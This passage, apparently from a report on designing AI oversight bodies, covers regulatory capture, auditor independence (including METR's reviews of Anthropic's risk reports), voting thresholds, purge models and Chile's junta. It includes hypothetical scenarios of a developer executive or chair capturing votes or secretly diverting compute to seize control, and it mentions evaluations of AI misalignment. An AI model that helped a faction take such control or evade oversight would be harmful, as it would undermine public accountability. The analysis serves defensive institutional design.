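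Some of Stigler's evidence comes from state limits on lorry weights. In the early 1930s, when lorries were taking business from the railways, Texas and Louisiana let them carry only 7,000 pounds if they served two or more railway stations. A lorry that served only one station, and so did not compete with the trains, could carry 14,000. Across the country, states allowed heavier lorries where farmers owned more of them and where the railways specialised in long journeys, on which lorries were less of a threat. A second test, on which occupations obtained licensing laws early, gave weaker results, and Stigler admitted that more than half of the estimates were not statistically significant.

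The theory partly fits AI, because a handful of developers have enormous sums at stake in each decision and can easily organise. But the harm that an AI oversight body exists to prevent may be a catastrophe rather than $25 a head, and people who believe that will take notice. Moss and Carpenter cite research showing that large, scattered groups organise more often than Stigler's theory predicts, especially after press coverage of a scandal. In 1980 Congress passed the Superfund law on toxic waste over the chemical industry's vehement objections, after national reporting on Love Canal, a polluted neighbourhood in New York State. The public is probably weakest while the danger from AI is still uncertain and technical, which is also when an oversight body makes many of its decisions.

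Stigler expected companies to use regulators mainly to keep out new competitors. An AI developer might do this by supporting safety rules that only a very large company can afford to follow. Moss and Carpenter think companies now more often press regulators to do less, which they call corrosive capture. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that hospitals, universities, lawyers, banks and media companies would also try to sway a central AI regulator, because AI threatens their incomes.

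### The price of silence

Stigler thought it was pointless to preach to regulators who served the railways, and that reformers had to change how regulators were rewarded. Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole worked out what this would take in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991), using a model with three levels. A legislature acts for the public, and a supervisor below it looks for evidence about a firm. The firm already knows the truth and gains if the evidence stays hidden.

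The reasoning is easiest to follow with invented numbers:

1. The legislature wants a power station, which will cost the firm either $60 million or $100 million to build. Only the firm knows which. To be sure of getting the station, the legislature has to offer $100 million, so a firm with low costs makes $40 million for nothing.
2. The supervisor investigates. Sometimes it finds proof that the cost is $60 million, and sometimes it finds nothing. It can hide proof but can't forge it.
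3. If the supervisor reports proof, the legislature pays only $60 million. The firm would therefore spend up to $40 million to keep the supervisor quiet.
4. The firm can't safely hand over cash, so it offers something less direct, such as a well-paid job in two years' time. Suppose that half the value is lost on the way. The firm's best offer is then worth $20 million to the supervisor.
5. If the legislature promises $15 million for proof, the firm can outbid it. It spends $32 million on favours worth $16 million to the supervisor and still comes out $8 million ahead. If the legislature promises $21 million, the firm cannot match it, and the public still saves $19 million.

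If the firm gains *G* from the supervisor's silence and a fraction *k* of what it spends reaches the supervisor, the reward for reporting must exceed *kG*. Here *kG* is 0.5 × $40 million, or $20 million.

The legislature can also reduce *G*. Laffont and Tirole conclude that the way to respond to the threat of capture is to lower interest groups' stakes in regulation. For example, the legislature could agree to pay the station's actual cost plus a modest profit. If a low-cost firm then gained only $10 million from hiding the truth, a reward just above $5 million would be enough. But the firm would have less reason to keep its costs down.

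In AI, the sums are too large for a simple reward to be practical. Suppose a member of an oversight body finds evidence that would delay a new system by three months, and the delay would cost the developer $2 billion. With *k* at one half, the developer could offer favours worth $1 billion, and no government will pay an official that much for a report. The body's designers would have to reduce *kG*, the value of those favours, instead. They can lower *k* by banning gifts, shares and, for a cooling-off period, jobs with the developer. They can lower *G* by making an honest report less expensive for the developer, perhaps by letting it fix the problem and retest within two weeks. A member who could lose their career for hiding evidence also needs a smaller reward for reporting it.

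Two of the model's assumptions fit AI badly. Supervisors in the model cannot forge evidence, but tests of AI systems give false alarms, so a large reward would tempt a member to exaggerate an ambiguous result. The model also assumes that the supervisor holds the evidence. An AI developer usually runs the tests itself and decides what the supervisor will see, so it doesn't need to pay anyone to stay silent.

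### Jobs, information and shared outlook

In 2006 Dal Bó described the evidence on the causes and effects of capture as scarce, and in 2014 Moss and Carpenter thought this was still broadly true. The existing evidence concerns three ways an industry can influence its overseers.

The best-known route to regulatory capture is the revolving door, the movement of staff between a regulator and the companies it regulates. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that patent examiners in the United States granted more patents to firms that later hired them. The examiners were also more lenient towards other likely employers, and the resulting patents were of lower quality. But the prospect of a private job can also make regulators stricter. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) traced the careers of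 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, across 284 civil cases. The main results were consistent with lawyers who want private jobs pursuing cases harder to show their skill, although smaller parts of the data pointed towards favours for future employers.

The difference may lie in what the future employer wants. A law firm wants someone who wins cases, while a company applying for patents benefits from a lenient examiner. An AI developer might hire a former overseer for their skill in finding dangerous behaviour or to reward past approvals, and the overseer may not know in advance which it will be.

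The second route to capture is through regulators' dependence on the firm for information. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists rapid innovation, concentrated resources and a gap in knowledge between industry and regulators as conditions that make capture more likely, and AI has all of them. Moss and Carpenter describe work by Nolan McCarty on how policy can favour industry even when every regulator is honest. In a complex field, regulators must ask companies how things work, and the companies can shape the answers. McCarty adds that the resulting policy may still be better for the public than banning the activity or leaving it unregulated.

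The last route is a shared outlook, which James Kwak calls cultural capture. Regulators who spend their days with an industry's experts may adopt their worldview and sincerely believe that what helps the industry helps the public. Rewards and bans on later employment do little to prevent this, since these regulators aren't hiding anything. Luigi Zingales asks whether the same happens to academic economists, whose supposedly neutral advice regulators rely on.

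In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) looked for these routes by interviewing 17 experts on US AI policy about how industry influences it and which outcomes would amount to capture. Influence over which problems policymakers discuss came up in 15 interviews and advocacy, such as lobbying, in 13. Ten interviews touched on the capture of academics and nine on companies' management of information. Cultural capture through the industry's high status came up in seven, as did influence over the media. The experts worried mainly that industry would bring about weak rules, no rules, or rules that overemphasize some goals at the expense of others. These outcomes are closer to corrosive capture than to the barriers against competitors that Stigler described. The counts indicate where a small group of informed people see pressure, but not how often that pressure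 changes a decision.

### The case that critics see capture too often

In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission, the first national railway regulator. Olney wrote that the older such a commission gets, the more it will "take the business and railroad view of things". Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter, which generations of scholars have quoted as proof of capture, proves only that one interested observer expected it.

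They ask anyone who alleges capture to establish three things. The first is what the public interest required, stated in terms that could be proved wrong. The second is that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry. The third is that the industry deliberately pushed for the change, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. Showing who gained is not enough, since almost any rule benefits someone.

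Several famous cases fall short of this standard. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to open more of the radio spectrum to broadcasters, and later writers blamed the quiet influence of existing stations. David Moss and Jonathan Decker found no evidence of such pressure, and every major interest group, including listeners, had supported the decision. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, commentators called the Minerals Management Service a rubber stamp for the oil company BP. Christopher Carrigan found that industry did influence the agency, but so did voters and legislators, who had given it aims that may have been incompatible.

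Carpenter and Moss also separate weak capture from strong. Under weak capture, an industry's influence makes regulation worse, but the public is still better off than with no regulation. Under strong capture, the public would do better to abolish the arrangement or replace it entirely. Suppose a regulator's work is worth 100 to the public and costs 40, for a net benefit of 60. If capture destroys 30 of that, the public still gains 30 and should repair the regulator. If capture destroys 70, the public loses 10 by keeping it. They suspect that weak capture is widespread and strong capture rare.

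If an AI oversight body treated every past job at a developer as proof of capture, it would be left with only outsiders, who may rely even more on the developer's advisers. Moss and Carpenter report that health agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration have stayed more independent of industry than the American firearms regulator, partly because they built their own scientific expertise. McCarty recommends that regulators offer specialists training and careers that don't lead through the industry. That takes years, so a new AI body would probably have to start with people who have industry ties, disclose those ties, and add critics from elsewhere.

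Carpenter and Moss accept that the strict standard of proof will miss some real capture. The standard is sensible for deciding whether to abolish an agency. The people designing a new oversight body can act on much less evidence, because a disclosure rule or an independent technical staff is worth having even if nobody ever proves that a member was captured.

### Outside reviewers of AI companies in 2026

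METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its systems. Any AI oversight body would need people to do this kind of work, though METR is not itself an oversight body because it has no power to stop Anthropic.

In October 2026 METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto their review or redact any part of it. It did neither, and the review was critical. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough, and they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". In May, METR (2026) had also found that an earlier report did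 not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of AI automating research, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

This shows how much a reviewer can depend on the company under review, though by Carpenter and Moss's standard it is not evidence of capture. Jurkovic and colleagues could criticise the reasoning in Anthropic's report, but they had little chance of discovering something the report left out.

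By then, Anthropic had announced different terms for future work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and states that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that the six evaluators work in the company's offices on its equipment. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company can no longer veto their conclusions but can still require some redactions.

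The first results came in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July but thought it plausible that the company's models had already crossed its early-warning threshold. Readers could not fully check the reasoning behind METR's wider *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to disclose the redactions and describe the important gaps. Closer access had made the evaluators less dependent on what the company chose to write down but left the public relying on the evaluators' word.

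Such access could also make a shared outlook more likely. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small, that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has, and that it is too close to the company to be independent. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges compares this with accounting, where such relationships would normally disqualify an auditor. Gyges identifies a real conflict of interest but no case in which it changed a finding, and METR's published disagreements with Anthropic count against the harshest reading of the criticism. Few people can do this work, and many of them know each other, so an evaluator with no such ties might also be much less skilled.

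Illinois took a more formal approach in July 2026, when it enacted a law requiring each large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies, whichever is later. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that no other state requires this and that the auditor must have technical expertise in AI safety. WSGR Data Advisor reports that developers must give auditors all the material they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of published documents. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, which describes the bill before it became law, adds that the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer beyond the fee, and that the fee cannot depend on the audit's result.

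These rules lower *k* in Laffont and Tirole's terms, because they close off the simplest ways to pay for silence. But the developer still hires the auditor, and an auditor who hopes for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, also explains that the audit checks whether a developer has followed its own published safety framework, not whether its safeguards are adequate. A developer that promises little can therefore pass easily. The Center supports the law anyway, partly because it expects the audit requirement to create a profession of AI auditors, who are now in short supply.

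The greatest weakness may be at the top of the three-level model. DLA Piper (2026) points out that the law gives no state body an explicit right to see the unredacted audit reports, although developers must keep them while they deploy a frontier model and for five years afterwards. An honest auditor could record serious evidence that public officials might never read.

### A vote already won

Studies of capture deal with prices, licences and safety rules, and none of the cases above ended in an attempt to take over a state. The link from capture to seizure is therefore an inference, though a fairly direct one. Someone who wants to misuse an oversight body's authority needs votes. Asking for them is dangerous because any member who refuses can expose the plan, but that person can get a captured member's vote without asking.

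Suppose a nine-member oversight body needs five votes to put all of a developer's compute under emergency control. The developer's chief executive sits on the body and wants that control for personal use. Two other members are in on the plan, so the executive needs two more votes. Two of the remaining six always accept the developer's technical assessments, so the executive only has to make sure that the next assessment describes an emergency. Both will then vote yes in good faith, and there will be no suspicious messages to or from either one for anyone to find.

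Open logs and investigations are much better at catching conspirators than at catching people who are sincerely mistaken. Raising the threshold to seven or eight votes helps only if the other members have another source of information. Otherwise a slanted assessment could sway them too, as one swayed the independent members in the Apex story.

Captured members may also end up serving someone they never chose. If they came to trust a developer under careful leaders, they may keep trusting it after a faction takes control of the company, and nothing in their routine would alert them to the change.

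Kwak proposes placing independent "devil's advocates" inside agencies to argue the contrary view, and they would be most useful at such moments. An oversight body could require one before any vote on expanding its own powers or the developer's, and give the advocate a technical staff and access to evidence that the developer did not prepare.

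## Voting rules, vetoes and purges inside a small body

The voting threshold is the number of members who must agree before a decision takes effect, so it determines how many colleagues a plotter must recruit or mislead. A higher threshold makes misuse harder, but it also makes the body's legitimate work harder. It offers little protection if members can first expel the colleagues who would vote no.

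### What a higher threshold costs

Suppose a body has ten members. Each has a 10% chance of joining a plot and a 90% chance of backing a sound decision, and each decides independently. If each member supports a proposal with probability *p*, the chance that exactly *k* members support it is C(10, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(10 − *k*), where C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* people out of ten. The chance that the proposal passes is the sum of these chances for every *k* from the number of votes needed to pass up to ten.

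| Votes needed | Chance that a plot passes | Chance that a sound decision passes |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.015% (1 in 6,800) | 99.8% |
| 7 | 1 in 110,000 | 98.7% |
| 8 | 1 in 2.7 million | 93.0% |
| 9 | 1 in 110 million | 73.6% |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 34.9% |

Raising the threshold from six votes to eight makes a plot almost 400 times less likely and loses about seven sound decisions in a hundred. Raising it from eight to ten loses another 58 in a hundred, when the chance of a plot was already one in millions. These losses add up. A body that had to take five sound decisions in a row would manage all five 99% of the time with a threshold of six, 70% with eight and less than 1% with ten.

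The assumption that members decide independently is weak, because they may owe their seats to the same person, read the same briefing or fear the same rival. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a crisis in which a persuasive leader has a 60% chance of winning over each member, and that the chance is about 7.4% otherwise. The average is still 10%, but a plot now gets six votes about 3.2% of the time, more than 200 times as often as when members were independent. Even a ten-vote rule would let it through 0.03% of the time, twice the risk of the six-vote rule with independent members. So a body with a modest threshold and members who think separately can be safer than one that requires unanimity but whose members all listen to the same person.

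A voting threshold also does not help when members plot to block action. If a decision needs six votes out of ten, five members can stop it. If it needs eight, three can, and if it needs all ten, one can. If each member independently has a 10% chance of bad intent, a body of ten has a 65% chance of containing at least one such member. Under a unanimity rule, that member could keep a dangerous system running by voting against shutting it down.

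What happens when a vote fails therefore matters as much as the number of votes required. The committee in *AI 2027* required every member's approval only for changes to the Spec, where disagreement leaves the old Spec in force. Stopping an AI system needs a lower threshold. The rules could let any four members order a two-week pause and require six to extend it. A sound pause would then almost never fail. A malicious one would get four votes about 1.3% of the time, assuming members act independently, and would expire after two weeks, though even that could be worth a lot to a member secretly helping a rival developer. Emergency powers could lapse unless eight members voted to renew them, so that a deadlock would end them.

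Small drafting details can undo voting safeguards. If a ten-member body decides by "a majority of members present" and six members make a quorum, four members can pass a decision when only six attend. A chair could keep attendance low by calling a meeting at short notice, and would have plenty of excuses to do so during an AI race.

### Which groups would purge their own members

So far we have assumed that the ten members stay the same. If members can expel each other, plotters who are short of votes may start by expelling their opponents. The economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin worked out when this is likely in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008).

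In one theory of purges, each person has some amount of power, such as votes, guns or money. A group can expel everyone else if it holds more than a set share of the total power of those still inside, and that share must be at least half. Expulsion is permanent. Everyone prefers to be inside, and those inside prefer to share with fewer people. Nobody can make a binding promise to spare an ally later, so a member invited to join a purge has to consider who would be expelled next.

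This leads to a definition that sounds circular. A group is stable if it has no winning subgroup (one strong enough to expel the rest) that is itself stable. It isn't really circular, because one can start with a single person and work upwards. For members with equal power who can expel others by a strict majority, it goes like this:

- **One member** is stable, because there is nobody left to expel.
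- **Two members** are stable, because one is not a majority of two.
- **Three members** are not. Any two can expel the third, and they can then trust each other, since a pair is stable.
- **Four members** are stable. A purge would take three votes, but a group of three would go on to expel one of its own, and whoever expected to be that person would refuse to start.
- **Five, six or seven members** shrink to four, because four are a majority in each case and a group of four is stable.
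- **Eight members** are stable. A purge would take at least five votes, and groups of five, six and seven all shrink to four, so some of the purgers would be voting for their own removal.

The stable sizes are therefore 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, doubling each time, so a body of ten is unstable. Six members could expel the other four, but they can foresee that two of the six would be expelled soon afterwards. A group of seven would also shrink again, and a group of nine would shrink to eight. Only a group of eight can carry out a purge and then stop, so the theory predicts that ten members will become eight. It doesn't predict which two will be expelled, since the members are all alike.

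Small changes in the rules can change the result. If the chair has a casting vote in a tie, and the post passes to another member whenever the chair is expelled, a body of two is no longer stable, because the chair can outvote the other member. Applying the same reasoning to larger bodies, the stable sizes become 1, 3 and 7, so a body of ten shrinks to seven.

| Votes needed to expel | Stable sizes up to ten | What happens to a body of ten |
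|---|---|---|
| More than half | 1, 2, 4, 8 | Shrinks to eight |
| At least two thirds | 1, 2, 4, 7 | Shrinks to seven |
| At least three quarters | 1, 2, 3, 5, 7, 10 | Stays at ten |

With a two-thirds rule, seven votes out of ten are enough for a purge. The seven who remain are safe from each other, because a further purge would take at least five of them, and groups of five and six are both unstable. The stricter rule therefore ends with a smaller body than a simple majority would. With a three-quarters rule, a purge takes eight votes, but groups of eight and nine are both unstable, so nobody is expelled. Anyone who writes an expulsion rule should do this calculation for the actual number of seats and not assume that a higher threshold is always safer. A rule that nobody could ever be expelled would prevent purges, but it would also protect a member caught tampering with the AI.

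No real committee calculates like this, and the theory leaves out much of what holds people together, such as friendship, reputation and the hope of working together again. It also assumes that an empty seat stays empty. If someone outside the body fills each vacancy promptly, the purgers may gain nothing. But it takes little mathematics to see the basic point, which is that a member who helps remove three colleagues by a bare majority shows the survivors how easily it can be done.

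**Unequal members.** Power is often unequal even when votes are equal. One member might run the developer that trains the AI, another might command the security staff, and a third might have only a vote. Suppose three members have power of 3, 4 and 5, which makes 12 in total, so a winning group needs more than 6. Any two of them can expel the third. But the stronger member of any pair would then have more than half of the pair's power, and could expel the weaker one:

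- In a pair with 3 and 4, the member with 4 has more than half of 7.
- In a pair with 3 and 5, the member with 5 has more than half of 8.
- In a pair with 4 and 5, the member with 5 has more than half of 9.

No pair forms, because the weaker partner would be helping to cause their own removal. Nobody can win alone either, since the strongest member has only 5 out of 12. All three stay because no two of them trust each other enough to remove the third.

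Having more power can even put a member at a disadvantage. If a fourth member with power 10 joined those three, the total would be 22, and the original three would have 12, enough to expel the newcomer. They could do so safely because they are stable on their own, whereas any smaller group that included the newcomer would end with the newcomer ruling alone.

*Do Juntas Lead to Personal Rule?* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2009) applies this kind of reasoning to military governments. Under the theory, a junta need not end in personal rule, because one member can expel everyone else only with more than half of the total power. If the strongest of the three members in the example grew from 5 to 7, nothing would change, because 7 is exactly half of the total of 14. At 8, that member could dismiss the other two. The growing imbalance appears to make no difference until that threshold is crossed,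 so the other members need to notice it while they can still act.

### Regular meetings and shared information

*The foundations of limited authoritarian government* (Boix and Svolik, 2013) argues that dictators set up councils and legislatures that might get in their way because these institutions help a ruler and the ruler's allies keep a bargain. The ruler promises to share power, but dictatorships are secretive, so the allies can't easily tell whether the ruler is keeping the promise. Their only way to punish the ruler is to rebel, which is dangerous. They may therefore wait too long when the ruler is cheating, or rebel over a misunderstanding.

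Regular meetings make a ruler's allies less likely to miss a power grab or to suspect an honest ruler of one. Allies who sit on the same council can compare what each has seen, and an honest ruler can explain something that looked suspicious. The ruler also knows that the allies will discover a power grab while it is still small, which makes it less worth trying.

For example, suppose the chair of an AI oversight body moves 2% of the developer's computing power each month to a project that only the chair controls. One member sees an odd line in the budget, another hears that three engineers have changed teams, and another signs a routine security exemption. None of these is worth a confrontation. If the rules require members to report all such changes to each other every month, they could see the pattern when the project has 4% or 6% of the compute. If they find out after two and a half years,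 the project will have 60% of the compute, and the chair will already have gone from 5 to 8 in the terms of the previous example.

But information isn't enough unless members can act on it. Boix and Svolik stress that sharing power works only when it is backed by "a credible threat of a rebellion", so councils fail when the ruler has become too strong for the allies to resist.

Giving members the ability to resist a power grab brings back the guardian problem. Paine describes a "threat-enhancing effect", in which a share of power also gives a rival better means to overthrow the ruler, and concludes that sharing power does not clearly solve the problem of broken promises. A review by Meng, Paine and Powell (2023) lists appointing a defence minister as one way dictators share power, and handing over that post might well worry them. An oversight body that lets each member freeze part of the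 AI system carries a similar risk, because a member who can use the freeze to resist a power grab could also use it to force concessions from the rest.

### Chile's junta

Chile's military government is one of the few modern cases of a small ruling body that adopted a strict unanimity rule and whose minutes scholars can read. In September 1973 the armed forces overthrew the elected president, Salvador Allende, and began violently repressing the left. A junta of four took power: General Augusto Pinochet of the army, Admiral José Toribio Merino of the navy, General Gustavo Leigh of the air force and General César Mendoza, head of the Carabineros, the national police. Its record bears on whether members with equal votes can stop one of them from taking all the power, though a junta that itself seized power is not a model of good government.

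The coup did not settle how the four would share power. Barros (2002), in *The Constitution of the Exception*, describes this as an open question at the start: one service might have dominated the executive, or the commanders might have found a way to divide it. One idea was that the presidency would rotate among them. They dropped it. The legal changes that followed gave Pinochet the presidency, but they also gave each of the four commanders a veto over new laws. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights' *Report on the Situation of Human Rights in Chile*, published in 1985, sets out the sequence:

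- In November 1973 the junta declared that it held the power to make laws and change the constitution, through decree laws signed by all its members.
- In June 1974 the junta adopted a statute that required unanimous decisions. The same statute gave executive power to the junta's president, who was Pinochet.
- On 17 December 1974 Pinochet also became President of the Republic.
- In 1976 the members exempted themselves from the usual rules on military retirement. From then on they would serve until death, resignation or permanent incapacity.

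The last of these is pure self-entrenchment. The junta had announced in 1973 that it was taking office "solely for the period the circumstances so require". The unanimity requirement did not prevent it from staying longer, because all four members gained from staying.

Leigh resisted Pinochet more openly than any other member, and Pinochet and the other two commanders forced him out in July 1978. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights lists his departure as a resignation, but the other three removed him even though the statute had no procedure for expelling a member. A member's veto therefore does not necessarily prevent the others from removing him.

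However, the seat belonged to whoever commanded the air force, so General Fernando Matthei took it over, with the same veto. In the theory of ruling coalitions, a purge makes the group smaller, but Pinochet's removal of a difficult colleague left the junta the same size, and he still had to deal with the air force.

### One-man rule or a committee of four

The usual account of these years is that Pinochet soon ruled alone. Genaro Arriagada, a scholar who later directed the campaign against Pinochet in the 1988 plebiscite, showed how Pinochet manipulated army promotions and retirements to cut short the careers of possible rivals. Many dictators do something similar, and Egorov and Sonin's research survey, *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (2026), lists hiring loyalists for jobs that need competence as a common pattern in such regimes. Other political scientists built on Arriagada's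 work and treated Chile as a textbook case of personal dictatorship, in which the junta merely approved Pinochet's decisions.

The political scientist Robert Barros started from that view but gave it up while working in the archives. Drawing on records that included verbatim junta minutes, lent to him by a retired officer he promised never to name, he argues in *Constitutionalism and Dictatorship* that the dictatorship was never personal. Pinochet ran the executive, but the junta's unanimity rule meant that he could not make law without the navy, the air force and the police. When he tried to take both executive and legislative power, the commanders of the navy and air force stopped him. Barros sees the 1980 constitution as a compromise that ended this dispute and left the junta's structure unchanged because the other commanders had defended it. His 2001 article, *Personalization and Institutional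 Constraints*, adds that collective rule can be as durable as the rule of one man.

Under Chile's 1980 constitution, the junta's unanimity rule protected Pinochet and the navy from each other. The constitution named Pinochet president for another eight years. He gave up his own seat on the junta, but the general who replaced him there served at his pleasure. Because the junta still needed unanimity, Pinochet could block any law or constitutional change through that general's vote, although he had no formal veto.

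The procedure for choosing the next president shows how a second rule can weaken a veto. In 1988 the commanders had to agree unanimously on a candidate, whom voters would then accept or reject. If the commanders could not agree, the National Security Council would choose the candidate by simple majority. For this purpose its eight members were Pinochet, the four members of the junta, the president of the Supreme Court, the chairman of an advisory Council of State and the comptroller general, whom Pinochet had appointed with the junta's agreement. A commander who objected to Pinochet could therefore force a vote in a larger body but could not be sure of stopping him. The commanders nominated Pinochet. An AI body's effective voting threshold is likewise that of its easiest route to a decision, which may be an emergency procedure or an appeal to a friendlier committee rather than the main procedure.

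The constitution adopted under Chile's junta created a constitutional court, which ruled in 1985 that an independent electoral tribunal had to supervise the plebiscite. *Even Custom Shoes Bind* (Barros, 2002) reports that the opposition and foreign critics had seen the constitution as a façade for authoritarian rule. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights concluded in 1985 that power was concentrated in the junta "and especially in the President of the Republic". It judged the court's powers to be very limited, which was a fair reading of the text, but the constitution's critics, and perhaps the junta too, underestimated how the judges would use those powers.

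### The night of the plebiscite

On 5 October 1988 Chileans voted on whether Pinochet should have eight more years. He lost by 54.7% to 43%. Peter Kornbluh's *Oscars* (2013), a collection of declassified American documents, describes a plan to stop this result from taking effect. The government would delay the count, announce that Pinochet was ahead and call his supporters into the streets. When the opposition reacted, the army would step in to restore order and suspend the vote.

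A declassified military intelligence report, the DIA's *Chilean Junta Meeting the Night of the Plebiscite*, describes what happened among the commanders. Early in the evening the government cut the junta's members off from the official results, which came over the army's network, so they had to follow the opposition's count. Around midnight Merino was about to go to bed, but the others insisted on a meeting with Pinochet. On his way in, Matthei told reporters that the No side appeared to have won, in order to narrow Pinochet's options.

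The meeting began just after one in the morning. Pinochet was very angry and had a document ready for the commanders to sign that would give him extraordinary powers. He talked about having the armed forces seize the capital. Matthei refused both times Pinochet asked. Pinochet then asked General Rodolfo Stange, who now headed the police, and General Humberto Gordon, who represented the army, and they refused too. According to the DIA report, this left him no alternative but to accept the result. The report is marked as not finally evaluated intelligence, and several versions of that night reached the press, so the details may be wrong.

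On this account, the unanimity rule did not decide the outcome, because at least three of the four members refused and Pinochet would have lost under a simple majority too. Gordon's refusal is especially hard to explain by the rules, since Pinochet could remove him and should have been able to count on his vote. It makes more sense as an example of what Naunihal Singh found in Ghana, where soldiers backed whichever side they expected to win. By one in the morning, one commander had told the press that Pinochet had lost, another had just refused to help him, and nobody in the room could think that the armed forces were united behind him.

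The plan also faced other obstacles, and nobody can say which obstacle was essential. Kornbluh reports that the Carabineros had already refused an order to lift their cordon against street demonstrations, which deprived Pinochet of the disorder he needed. The opposition had a fast parallel vote count, and hundreds of foreign observers were in the country. The American government had learned of the plan, and in the days before the vote it warned Chilean ministers, officers and Pinochet himself against it and asked Margaret Thatcher's government to do the same in private.

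The more defensible claim is that collective rule had kept the other commanders powerful enough for their refusal to matter. After fifteen years Pinochet still needed their signatures, and they still had their own forces and offices and some standing with the public. Barros also emphasizes this independence. He traces the unanimity rule to the long history of Chile's armed forces as separate, independent services, and concludes that a plural ruling group is the basic condition for limits on undemocratic power. This is strong evidence that the junta was not a rubber stamp, but weaker evidence that voting rules work on their own, because in Chile the rules and the separate forces were always present together.

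His critics are right that the four vetoes protected the commanders from each other but did not protect the prisoners, the banned parties or the voters of 1980. Those voters were asked to approve the constitution in a plebiscite that had no electoral rolls and counted blank ballots as votes in favour. Barros himself shows that nothing restrained the junta before 1981 when its members agreed, and that the courts failed to protect people from the repression that followed the coup. He also argues that collective rule made the dictatorship more durable. If so, a public living under a self-serving committee might have to wait a long time for it to collapse.

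An AI oversight body would resemble Chile's junta in its voting rule, but its members would be much less able to resist. Matthei could refuse Pinochet because he commanded an air force and had heard the plebiscite result from people Pinochet did not control. A member of an AI body usually has only a vote and briefings from the developer. If the chair could instruct the AI without that vote, the chair would not need the members to sign anything or even to meet.

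## Counterbalancing: rival forces, rival overseers and rival AI projects

Counterbalancing means deliberately setting up a second force or office that can resist the first and is outside its chain of command. This gives the second one the kind of independence that Matthei had from Pinochet. For an AI oversight body, the counterweight could be an auditor with its own computing power, a second committee or a rival AI project.

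Separation of duties resembles counterbalancing but protects against less. It splits one task between several people so that nobody can finish it alone. An AI developer might require one engineer to approve another's change to the model spec, which stops a dishonest engineer from changing it alone. But both engineers work for the same chief executive, who can replace whichever one objects, as Rome's two Praetorian prefects both depended on the emperor.

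An AI company can act as a counterweight to a rival only if it can see what the rival is doing and do something about it. Ordinary competition doesn't give it that power. Rival companies answer to different people, but they compete for customers and have no right to enter each other's data centres or stop each other's training runs.

### Second armies in Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria

Between March 1949 and the end of 1980, plotters attempted 55 coups in Arab states, and half of them succeeded. Syria had three successful coups in 1949 alone. Yet by 1999 Hafez al-Asad had ruled Syria for 29 years and Saddam Hussein had ruled Iraq for 20, despite military defeats, and the Saudi royal family was still in power. Quinlivan (1999), in *Coup-Proofing*, attributes the regimes' survival to practices that all three shared. They gave the most sensitive posts to people with special loyalties, built a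 second army, and had several security agencies watch the army and one another. They also trained regular officers well and funded all of these measures.

Each regime relied on what Quinlivan calls a "community of trust", a group whose members were willing to act together. Ibn Saud, who founded the Saudi state, began his conquest of Arabia with about sixty such men. Saddam relied on relatives and people from his home town of Tikrit, and Asad on fellow Alawites, a religious minority.

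The size of the group limited what a ruler could do with it. Alawites made up 12% of Syrians, and men aged 20 to 39 made up 11.4% of the population. If every Alawite man of that age had joined the security forces, there would have been 13.7 of them for every 1,000 Syrians. The United States has slightly more than 2 police officers per 1,000 people, but a government facing an internal conflict like Northern Ireland's may need 20. Even a fully mobilised community of trust could therefore barely control a hostile country, and couldn't fill a large army as well. Rulers had to recruit soldiers from other groups and keep their most trusted people for the units closest to them.

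AI could remove this limit. A ruler with one trusted AI system could copy it into every post the system could fill, without having to recruit anyone less loyal.

**Parallel militaries.** According to Quinlivan, a second army has to be able to fight any disloyal troops near the capital, carry weapons similar to the regular army's so that plotters take it seriously, and report to the ruler without going through the defence ministry. It can be smaller than the regular army and doesn't have to be able to win a civil war. Saudi Arabia moved its regular army to bases near the borders and stationed much of its National Guard between the army and the capital. The Guard recruits from tribes that stayed loyal to Ibn Saud during a revolt in 1929.

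Iraq's Republican Guard outgrew its original purpose. It had roughly one brigade when the war with Iran began in 1980. In 1987 Saddam and his commanders feared defeat and decided to expand the Guard, which eventually reached 28 brigades. Tikrit could not supply that many men, so the Guard recruited from many communities and put more weight on skill. After the Gulf War the regime formed a Special Republican Guard, whose duties included protecting it from the ordinary Republican Guard.

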